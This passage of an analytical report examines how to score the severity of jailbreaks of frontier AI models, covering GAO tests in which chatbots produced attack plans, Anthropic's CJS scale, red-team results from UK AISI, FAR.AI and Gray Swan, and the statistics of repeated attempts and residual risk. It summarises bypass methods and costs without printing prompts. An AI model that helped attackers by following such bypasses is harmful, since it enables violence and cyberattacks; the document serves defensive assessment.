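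GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, Brinsa explains. The word reached headlines, including that of FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), but it did not mean that an attack would succeed, which would also depend on factors such as traffic, weather and the police. The plans also varied in detail and quality. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that both explosives plans gave an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season and the other gave no timing. Brinsa writes that one plan targeted a convention center on a date when it had no event.

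The test has other limits. GAO tested each platform on one scenario, so the results cannot rank the companies, show whether any of the bypasses was universal, or indicate how often ordinary users would succeed. The companies say that their products have changed since the spring. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had tested paid US accounts, which the company moderates under separate rules. Still, GAO showed that four widely used products could each be made to help with a serious attack, and that the help passed a fairly serious check.

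### Comparing the output with the baseline

GAO also found that the information in the plans was not new. The platforms had assembled it in hours, and GAO thought the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. Whether the chatbots helped an attacker therefore depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and models the attacker already has. Someone who could already find every fact in the plan may still have saved a great deal of time. GAO's summary mentions no comparison group that planned the same attacks with a search engine, so its estimate of the time saved is less certain than its finding that the plans were viable.

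Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. Anthropic's draft compares a bypass with other companies' models and with publicly available resources such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and "fuzzers", which feed unusual input to a program to make it fail.

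Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and got it to discover the flaw, when no other tool or model could. The bypass would have been serious because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. Bypassing a present-day model's safeguards to get the same result would score zero because the baseline has changed. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker would gain nothing.

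A severity score therefore needs a date, and assessors may have to revise it when new tools come out. Careful researchers often demonstrate a bypass method on an old flaw because this puts nobody at risk. If assessors score only that output, they will record zero even if the same method would make the model find a new flaw as serious as Log4Shell in future software, so they also need to test the method on harder problems.

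Counting other companies' models among the tools attackers already have creates another difficulty. Suppose two developers release equally capable models and researchers bypass both in the same week. Each developer could point to the other's model and report that the bypass of its own model gave attackers nothing new. Each comparison would be accurate, yet attackers would have an ability they lacked a week earlier. A regulator could avoid this by assessing the two bypasses together, or by comparing both with the tools available before either model came out.

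The comparison must also be fair, with the other models given the same tasks, number of attempts and amount of human help. Assessors should publish success rates, which Anthropic did not do after the Amazon report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft turns these judgments into a level on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a bypass on four axes. The descriptions below combine the draft with Anthropic's earlier summary of the criteria, as reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

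| Axis | What assessors judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or techniques |
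| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

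Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Assessors judge capability gain by asking whether the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, and ease of weaponization by asking how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A method could produce excellent attack code but work only for someone who had spent years learning to prompt them.

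Assessors first score capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is zero, they stop and classify the bypass as CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "None" or "Informational". Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a level: Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The bypass may have produced something so dangerous that it needs a response regardless of the other scores, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that fixing it will take a long time. Or it may be considerably worse when combined with other bypasses that the developer hasn't yet fixed.

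A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability would let an attacker into half the world's servers. Assessors can correct for this weakness in the breadth axis by using their discretion to treat such a method as an emergency.

Letting assessors raise a level but not lower it also makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result. But a developer that wanted a low level could still score the axes leniently at the start, and a zero for capability gain would end the scoring. Anthropic doesn't say whether assessors may still raise a level after stopping at zero. They probably should be able to, since a regulator might have good reasons to worry about a method even if its first demonstration was harmless.

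### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The Amazon finding's scores depend heavily on how one reads the evidence. The scores below are illustrative and were made for this comparison, not taken from Anthropic, Amazon or the government. One column covers only what the researchers are known to have obtained. The other is based on the assumption that the same method would also have made Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

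| Axis | Known output only | If the method reached Mythos-level flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models produced the same results | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Low to moderate: several flaws in several programs, but mainly one type of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Moderate: the rewording was simple, but testing the repairs took further steps, some of them manual |
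| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero or high, depending on which rule applies |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably Medium or High |

Discoverability is hard to score because the finding fits both ends of the axis. Amazon was a trusted reporter and kept the details confidential, which should score zero. But Anthropic itself argued that the method was simple, and a method anyone could easily find should get the full score. The draft has no rule for which criterion takes priority. Simplicity seems the better guide, because a confidential report doesn't stop an attacker from discovering the same method independently. Confidentiality mattered even less after Katie Moussouris published a general description of the method.

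CJS-0 is the better-supported score for what Amazon reported, but no published test rules out the other column, and officials deciding on June 12 had even less evidence. They could have reduced the uncertainty considerably by running the method on a set of hard, unpublished flaws and checking whether Fable 5 found any that Opus 4.8 missed.

The rule on discretion would have been of limited help to the officials. No repair existed on June 12, which might have justified a higher level if the bypass had exploited a flaw that would take a long time to fix. But Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, so in hindsight this reason would have been weak.

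### The CNAS and Frontier Model Forum proposals

CNAS would have officials judge a bypass by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, but it extends across subjects such as hacking and biology, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. Depth, meaning whether the bypass survives long conversations and autonomous work, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. This omission matters because a method that keeps an AI agent attacking a network for hours would usually be much more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single forbidden answer, even if both worked on the same range of tasks. Anthropic's assessors might capture some of the difference under ease of weaponization, since the agent does more of the attacker's work.

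Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the bypass. It is lowest when only one sophisticated team can do so and highest when someone has published a ready-made prompt. CNAS treats a published prompt as worse than a published technique, because using a technique still takes some skill. Anthropic splits diffusion into discoverability and ease of weaponization.

"Unlocks" refers to how dangerous the resulting content is. CNAS's scale runs from content that is low in severity or already available to abilities that could cause severe harm and would otherwise be out of reach. Because the scale combines severity and availability, it doesn't clearly place content that is both severe and already available. The plans in GAO's test concerned mass casualties but consisted of information that was already available, so an official using the scale could defend placing them near either end.

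Anthropic's capability gain axis would also be a poor fit for GAO's plans, even if it were extended beyond cybersecurity. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary people, so they tested whether the chatbots would help a novice. Anthropic gives its highest score to output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert. This makes sense for hacking, because amateurs can already download plenty of tools. For explosives, a model that turns an amateur into a modestly competent attacker may be more worrying than one that helps an expert.

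CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining the axes. Officials would have to explain their overall judgment in words, which could make their judgments inconsistent but also keeps them from obscuring an important fact with a total score.

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026 is closer to Anthropic's. Ferreira describes it as a rating system, like those used for software flaws, that grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These roughly match Anthropic's first three axes. Ferreira does not list discoverability separately, but the description is short and may leave out parts of the proposal. The clearest change is that this scale comes from an industry body representing several leading developers.

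### Whether the scores can be added

Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they rank cases without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 for capability gain is worse than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, or that one point for capability gain matters as much as one point for discoverability. Adding the scores treats every point as equally important, both within a scale and across scales.

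There is a reasonable case for adding the scores on the four axes. If each point on any axis multiplied the expected harm by the same number, *k*, the expected harm from a bypass with scores *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* would be proportional to *k*<sup>*g + b + w + d*</sup>. If *k* were 3, a bypass with a total of 5 would be nine times as harmful as one with a total of 3. Adding the scores would then be the right way to combine the axes, and it would fit Anthropic's intention that each level be several times as serious as the last. Anthropic describes its scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests that it had something like this in mind.

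The assumption could be badly wrong. One bypass might score 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else. It gives expert-level results, but it took specialists months to find, works on one vulnerability and requires a lot of effort to use. Another bypass might also total 4 by scoring 1 on all four axes. It gives slight help with a few tasks to people who make some effort to find and use it. The first would interest a foreign intelligence service, which has the patience and skill to use it, and the second might interest an ordinary criminal. A regulator would probably want to respond differently to each.

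Publishing the four separate scores alongside the level would remove much of this problem. A regulator could then see why two bypasses had the same total and set its own rule, such as reviewing every bypass that scores 4 for capability gain.

### Who should do the grading

Anthropic drafted its scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have a commercial interest in how bypasses are graded. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running the scoring system for their own flaws. AI Frontiers describes a similar problem with individual reports. One of its writers, Adam Gleave, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, decide on their own when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

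Developers need to take part in the assessment because they have the logs, the unreleased models and the best knowledge of their own classifiers. But an outsider should run the comparison with other tools, where independence matters most. That comparison decides whether capability gain is zero, and a zero ends the scoring, so a developer could get a serious bypass dismissed by choosing easy tasks, without breaking any rule. CAISI or UK AISI could choose the tasks and run the models, and the developer could then comment on the result.

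Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of software security risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS, whose founding members include people from government agencies, banks and AI developers. Resilient Cyber's writer is also a founding member and acknowledges the bias. The proposal is still sensible, because groups with different interests checking one another are easier to trust than one industry checking itself. The Frontier Model Forum could spread a common scale quickly among developers, but it would not be independent of them.

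### Severity and the chance of an attack

The software industry has used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and Anthropic cited it as a model. It gave companies and governments a common language, but many of them came to use it to schedule repairs, fixing the highest-scoring flaws first. Resilient Cyber argues that this worked badly because the score measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. It cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random.

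Two other tools are meant to fill this gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 pieces of data to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organizations using it can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work a CVSS-based strategy requires. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision procedure that accounts for the circumstances of the organization at risk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced federal agencies' CVSS-based repair deadlines with SSVC.

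Anthropic's draft partly accounts for likelihood, since a bypass that is easy to find and use is more likely to cause trouble. But ratings on these axes are predictions based on the method itself, and they don't show whether people are using it. A Medium bypass that criminals are using today could deserve more urgent attention than a High one known only to a government laboratory.

An equivalent of EPSS for bypasses would be hard to build at present, because EPSS draws on attack data from several security companies, while most evidence about bypasses of a commercial model is in its developer's logs. But a developer can search its own logs for a newly reported method, which a software vendor usually cannot do on its customers' computers. Regulators could ask for that search in every severity assessment and report the result next to the score.

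The consequences also depend on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live computer systems by itself. The same bypass might produce embarrassing text in the chatbot but shut down a business through the other model. Anthropic's scale assigns the bypass the same level in both cases. That is useful to a regulator deciding about a model that millions of people use, but a hospital or power company would need to make its own assessment. In Resilient Cyber's experience with CVSS, most organizations never do this.

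### Narrow findings that combine

An attack on a computer network usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection once inside. Three bypasses that each unblock one step could all get modest scores, even though someone with all three could carry out most of the attack. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level when a bypass combines with other unresolved findings.

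To apply that rule, assessors need to know about the other findings. A developer can keep a list for its own models, but an attacker could use one company's model to find a flaw and a competitor's model to write the exploit. Under the central intake that CNAS proposes, CAISI and the NSA would see reports about both models. Without it, each developer could correctly score its own bypass as Low and never learn about the other half of the attack.

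## Estimating whether a partial bypass will become a complete one

A severity score describes what a bypass did when someone tested it. A regulator also has to consider that other people could turn a method that unblocks one task into one that unblocks hundreds. This possibility was one reason Amazon's finding in June alarmed officials.

Any estimate of the chance that a partial bypass will become a complete one has to specify who is searching for the complete bypass and for how long. A teenager with an afternoon and a government laboratory with a month will get very different results from the same model.

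### What a narrow bypass says about a universal one

Testers find narrow bypasses in almost every model, including models that have resisted long searches for a universal one. Another narrow bypass should therefore only slightly change a regulator's estimate of how likely a universal one is to follow.

Finding a narrow bypass should only slightly raise the estimated chance that a universal one is within reach, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a specialist team could find a universal bypass of a certain model within a month. Suppose also that testers find narrow bypasses in 95% of the models where a universal one is within reach, and in 80% of the models where it is not. Learning of a narrow bypass should then raise the official's estimate from 50% to about 54%. If the official instead learns that one method worked on several unrelated tasks, and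 this happens with 60% of the vulnerable models and 10% of the others, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 86%.

Officials can look for this stronger evidence themselves by trying the reported method, unchanged, on 20 tasks picked at random from the same class. If it fails on all 20, officials can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than about 14% of such tasks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a bypass as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so 20 failures would comfortably rule that out for the unchanged method. They would not rule out that someone could develop the method into something broader. To investigate that, a skilled team would have to spend a few days trying to broaden it, and officials would learn most from how far the team got.

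Developers have a reason to worry less about a bypass that stays narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a separate bypass for each exchange, the quality of the work falls and the effort required rises exponentially.

Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of steps depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the attacker has an even chance of getting each one past the safeguards. If every failure means starting over, the attacker will need about a million runs on average. An attacker who can keep the finished steps and retry only the failed one will need an average of about 40 attempts at individual steps. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest for a product that ends the session or suspends the account after a block.

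Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker could send the model up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually do, so a failure reflected the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The result suggests that good safeguards can keep narrow successes from adding up to a complete bypass even when the attacker can easily retry, though Anthropic designed both the safeguards and the test.

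### How quickly specialists find universal bypasses

The record of past models is a better starting point than any one narrow finding. Davies said in December 2025 that his team at UK AISI had bypassed every model it had tested. One model took about ten minutes, using a public attack the team already knew, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Computer Weekly reports that in the institute's review, the time to a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

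Davies credits this progress to the money and effort that companies put into particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers. More capable models were only slightly harder to bypass. In data from a public competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to bypass and others about five hours. A regulator therefore can't infer much about a new model's safeguards from how capable the model is or from a competitor's results.

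Despite the trend, the best models can still be bypassed. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own.

Narrow bypasses have become rarer too. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counted 130 working bypasses for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension in June cut the Fable 5 testing short, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum. The fall from 130 to 91 is more reliable because no such interruption affected it.

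Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". A team that spends months building tools and then breaks a model in six hours has done far more than six hours of work, but it can reuse those tools on the next model it tests. Attack methods are also improving, and UK AISI reports an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. A model that would have taken seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time today.

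Given this record, a regulator should assume that a specialist team with good access will probably find a universal bypass of a new model, possibly within hours or days. Evidence that a particular model is an exception has to come from tests of that model.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

Anthropic produced the best-known evidence of this kind. CNAS writes that in January 2026 Anthropic's defenses became the first to survive a large test without a universal bypass. Red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found only narrow bypasses.

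A standard calculation turns a result like this into a limit on the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt produces a universal bypass, and suppose that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were large, such a run of failures would be very unlikely. The largest value of *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success is the one for which

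(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

which works out at about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 198,000 attempts it gives an upper limit of about 1 in 66,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence.

Even a 1 in 66,000 chance of success per attempt is not especially reassuring when attackers can automate their attempts. At that rate, someone who made about 46,000 attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to compare four models. The true chance could be much lower, or zero.

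The rule of three also assumes that attempts are independent, and these were far from it. The red-teamers averaged one attempt every 31 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations on the previous one. If the 198,000 attempts amounted to 1,000 different approaches, the limit would be 3 in 1,000, or about 1 in 333, which is about 200 times weaker. When attempts share the same idea and fail for the same reason, the rule always makes the safeguards look better tested than they are.

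It may be better to count separate projects than messages, because people usually find a universal bypass through a long project in which each step builds on the last. If 30 teams had each tried and failed, the rule would put the next team's chance of success at no more than one in ten. That limit would apply only to a team with similar skill and methods, so failures by 30 amateur teams would be little evidence of what UK AISI could do.

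### The tests of Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports several searches, which differed in what they attacked as well as in size.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty program | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow bypasses, none universal |
| Private bounty program | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypasses |
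| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About five days on each of two approaches | Several narrow bypasses, none universal |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Bypass for single exchanges, partly extended to longer tasks |

The public program's 100,000 attempts put the upper limit on the chance of a universal bypass at about 1 in 33,000 per attempt, but its participants were attacking a different model with similar safeguards. The private program tested Fable 5 itself, but its 2,000 submissions support a weaker limit of about 1 in 670. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker might be able to do both.

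Most of the narrow bypasses in these tests stayed narrow. Both successes in the public program were on simpler tasks that defenders also perform, and both required an approach tailored to the task. Trajectory Labs had a more serious success, getting Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, but it needed five days to adapt its method to the final safeguards. Its other successes didn't carry over to new tasks either.

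Within a few hours, UK AISI's team had a bypass that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. About two days later, the team had extended the same approach to longer work in which the model uses tools, and sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. The team could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, but was working on changes that might achieve this and was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale.

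Given these details, Anthropic's and CNAS's accounts of the tests do not conflict. Anthropic could truthfully report no universal bypass on long autonomous tasks because UK AISI had not reliably completed any. CNAS was also right that UK AISI had extended its bypass to such tasks, but it left out that the extension worked only sometimes and only for parts of a task.

Anthropic benefited from its choice of definition. In its card, it reserves "universal" for a method that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and it built its tests around whole tasks such as creating ransomware. UK AISI's method for single exchanges might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's rule if it worked on more than three quarters of requests. Anthropic's stricter test is reasonable for hacking, where a single answer is rarely enough, but it would be much less reasonable for a weapons question that the model could answer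 fully in one reply.

UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a short testing period and that its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. It said the time taken should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. So the two days spent on Fable 5 do not show that its safeguards were stronger than GPT-5.5's safeguards, which were broken in six hours.

Even so, UK AISI's findings were better evidence than the Amazon report that a universal bypass was coming. Amazon's researchers had reached one type of task, while UK AISI had a method that was getting broader by the day. Anthropic had published UK AISI's findings on June 9, three days before the government acted. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". An official who feared that Fable 5's safeguards would soon fail could have made a respectable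 case from Anthropic's own document.

### What it costs to find a universal bypass

FAR.AI's cost comparison makes it easier to judge who could afford an attack. FAR.AI researchers broke known bypasses into basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. They then ran the same attacks on all four models and calculated the cost of finding a universal bypass with the toolkit.

Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and developing one for hacking alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal bypass for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok.

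The $14,000 figure has much the same limits as Anthropic's 198,000 attempts. It reflects how hard FAR.AI searched, and the real cost could be just above it or far higher. It also assumes a low-effort attacker using this toolkit. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and for some models it found that expertise increased the number of universal bypasses about tenfold. A ransomware gang could easily pay $14,000, though that price would deter most teenagers experimenting for fun.

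Five days after FAR.AI published these results, AI Frontiers published an article, co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, reporting that the most recent universal bypass had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 system card largely explains the apparent contradiction with FAR.AI's results. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, the card states that UK AISI found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing up to the launch on July 9, some in only hours. UK AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some inside information or access that ordinary users lack.

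AI Frontiers may have been referring to one of these bypasses or to a later one. Either way, a specialist team with inside access succeeded where an automated toolkit built from public attacks did not. The product may also have changed between the tests, since OpenAI says it reproduces reported bypasses, fixes them and tests again. FAR.AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol held against its attacks is still useful, because most attackers' capabilities are closer to those of its toolkit than to those of UK AISI. But the finding does not rule out a universal bypass.

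OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, searching automatically for universal bypasses. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that would cost 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. If Penligent's summary is right, UK AISI's experts could still find bypasses in every round. A regulator should therefore be cautious about accepting a developer's large automated search as evidence that outside experts will find nothing.

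### What break rates add up to over many attempts

Many tests report the share of attempts that succeed but not whether an attack works universally. Gray Swan publishes such rates for attacks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs public contests, and the latest tested 24 models in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break there, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest.

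Small rates can become large ones when attackers try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table applies this formula to Gray Swan's figures.

| Model and test | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November contest | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
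| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, November contest | 11.4% | 70% | Over 99% |

The difference between 1.4% and 5.7% matters a great deal to an attacker who will try ten times, but less to one who will try several hundred times and would almost certainly break both models. Strong safeguards mainly delay attackers, and how much that delay helps depends on whether the developer notices the failed attempts.

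These projections assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures. A determined person's fiftieth attempt is usually better than the first, which makes the formula's estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because attempts are sometimes so similar that they succeed or fail together.

Suppose a reader can try 1,000 phrasings on the puzzle publisher's chatbot, each testing a different possible weak point in its wording rules. Fourteen always produce a full crossword solution and the other 986 never do, so the break rate is 1.4%. A reader who picks one phrasing at random and repeats it 50 times has a 1.4% chance of success. A reader who tries 50 different phrasings at random has about a 51% chance, as the formula predicts. A reader who knows which 14 work will succeed every time.

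In this example, the break rate is very low even though 14 bypasses work every time, and any of them might also work on sudokus and chess problems. A low average over many attempts therefore can't rule out a universal bypass. To learn more, a regulator would need to see whether the successes are scattered across many methods or come from a few that nearly always work.

Gray Swan's totals suggest that real attackers' success rates also vary widely. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever broke a model. The formula would predict about that share if everyone had made ten or eleven attempts, but the average was more than 1,200. Many participants probably gave up early, while others were much more skilled or found something that worked and kept using it. Those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times. The 2.8%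 average therefore overstates the typical participant's success rate and greatly understates that of the best attackers, who are the people a regulator should worry about.

Break rates also depend on who decides that an attempt succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI models reviewed every apparent success, and the researchers counted it only if at least four agreed. Accepting a single lenient judge's verdict would produce a higher rate from the same conversations. Regulators should therefore be wary of comparing break rates from different testers.

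### Whether anyone has since found a universal bypass of Fable 5

No universal bypass of Fable 5 or its successors appears to be on public record as of early December 2026. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found one for Fable 5, although expert researchers were still trying. The public had had little time to test the model by then, since it had been available for only three days before the shutdown.

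0DIN reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed a bypass days before the suspension, and that the claim spread widely. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's response to what seems to be the same claim. Anthropic concluded that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also searched recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to get truly dangerous content. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the claim as described falls well short of a universal bypass.

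Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal bypass. It obtained working exploits in four sessions, but each time a weaker second model had to supply the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan failed on all 100 harmful questions. By the rule of three, that last result is consistent with a success rate of up to 3% on similar questions.

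The same card states that Anthropic knew of no "critical severity" bypass of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This may not rule out a universal bypass, because Anthropic's example of a critical one is universal, easy to find and use, and affects a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal bypass that took a government laboratory three months to find might not count as critical. The card's section on safeguard testing does not report how UK AISI's work on Fable 5 ended, which would be the most informative result.

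The lack of public reports of a universal bypass is some evidence that none exists, but its strength varies by subject. According to AI Frontiers, people who join Anthropic's bounty program for biological and chemical weapons cannot disclose a bypass without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it, so a universal bypass in those areas could exist without the public knowing. Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related bypasses of Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. A lack of reports there is somewhat stronger evidence, although criminals and intelligence services would keep quiet about a bypass in either area.

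None of this evidence covers Fable 5.2, which came out in November. It also can't show whether the safeguards running on June 12 would have lasted, because Anthropic added a new classifier before Fable 5 returned.

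## Estimating the risk that remains

Even a universal bypass causes harm only if someone uses it to do damage they could not otherwise have done. The developer's monitoring may catch the attacker first, the attack may fail anyway, or the model may provide nothing the attacker couldn't have found with a search engine. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after accounting for these possibilities. Any estimate is rough, but estimating each factor separately at least shows people which facts they disagree about.

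### Five terms that multiply

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. To judge a bypass, it helps to split the chance of success further, so that the effect of the safeguards is visible:

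residual risk = attackers × chance of a bypass × chance of avoiding detection × added chance of success × harm

The table applies this to a fictional model that could help criminals shut down a company's computers, using invented numbers. The central guesses multiply to $6 million a year, and the last column shows how much that figure changes when one term varies and the others stay fixed.

| Term | Central guess | Plausible range | Residual risk per year |
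|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers who try in a year | 200 | 100 to 400 | $3 million to $12 million |
| Chance that each obtains a bypass | 10% | 2% to 40% | $1.2 million to $24 million |
| Chance that nobody detects and stops the use in time | 30% | 10% to 60% | $2 million to $12 million |
| Added chance of success over the baseline | 5 percentage points | 0.25 to 25 points | $0.3 million to $30 million |
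| Harm from each success | $20 million | $10 million to $50 million | $3 million to $15 million |

Doubling any term doubles the result, so the terms differ in importance only because some are more uncertain than others. In this example, the added chance of success is the most uncertain. It can change the result by a factor of 100, because the hypothetical assessors can't tell whether the model helps criminals a great deal or hardly at all. They would learn more from a good study of that question than from another round of red-teaming. This exercise is called sensitivity analysis, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as a way to find the factors that most affect residual risk.

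The formula also shows why it matters how quickly a developer blocks a bypass that has become public. If someone posted an easy method and the chance of obtaining a bypass rose from 10% to 90%, the risk would rise to $54 million a year. But if the developer blocked the method after a week, the extra expected harm would be only about $0.9 million.

However, multiplying averages can give a badly wrong estimate, because the terms tend to rise together. A skilled attacker is more likely to find a bypass, to avoid detection and perhaps to make good use of the answers. The next table splits the same 200 attackers into two groups without changing the averages.

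| | 180 amateurs | 20 specialists | Average of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bypass | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Chance of avoiding detection | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| Added chance of success | 3 points | 23 points | 5 points |
| Expected extra successes per year | 0.07 | 1.90 | |

The two groups together produce about two extra successes a year, worth $39 million, whereas using averages gave 0.3 successes and $6 million. Assessors should therefore estimate the risk from each type of attacker separately and add the results.

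The formula also assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, but the model might increase the number of people who try or the harm from each successful attack. Anterola and colleagues include all three effects in their general equation, although their main calculation holds the harm from each success fixed.

### Why "partial" depends on the attacker

A bypass that reveals a random half of the answers needed for a harmful task is of little use to a beginner who needs all of them, but it gives someone missing only one answer an even chance of finishing.

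The same is true of a harmful project with five necessary steps. If a bypass unblocks each step independently half the time, a novice who needs help with all five gets through with probability

(1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32,

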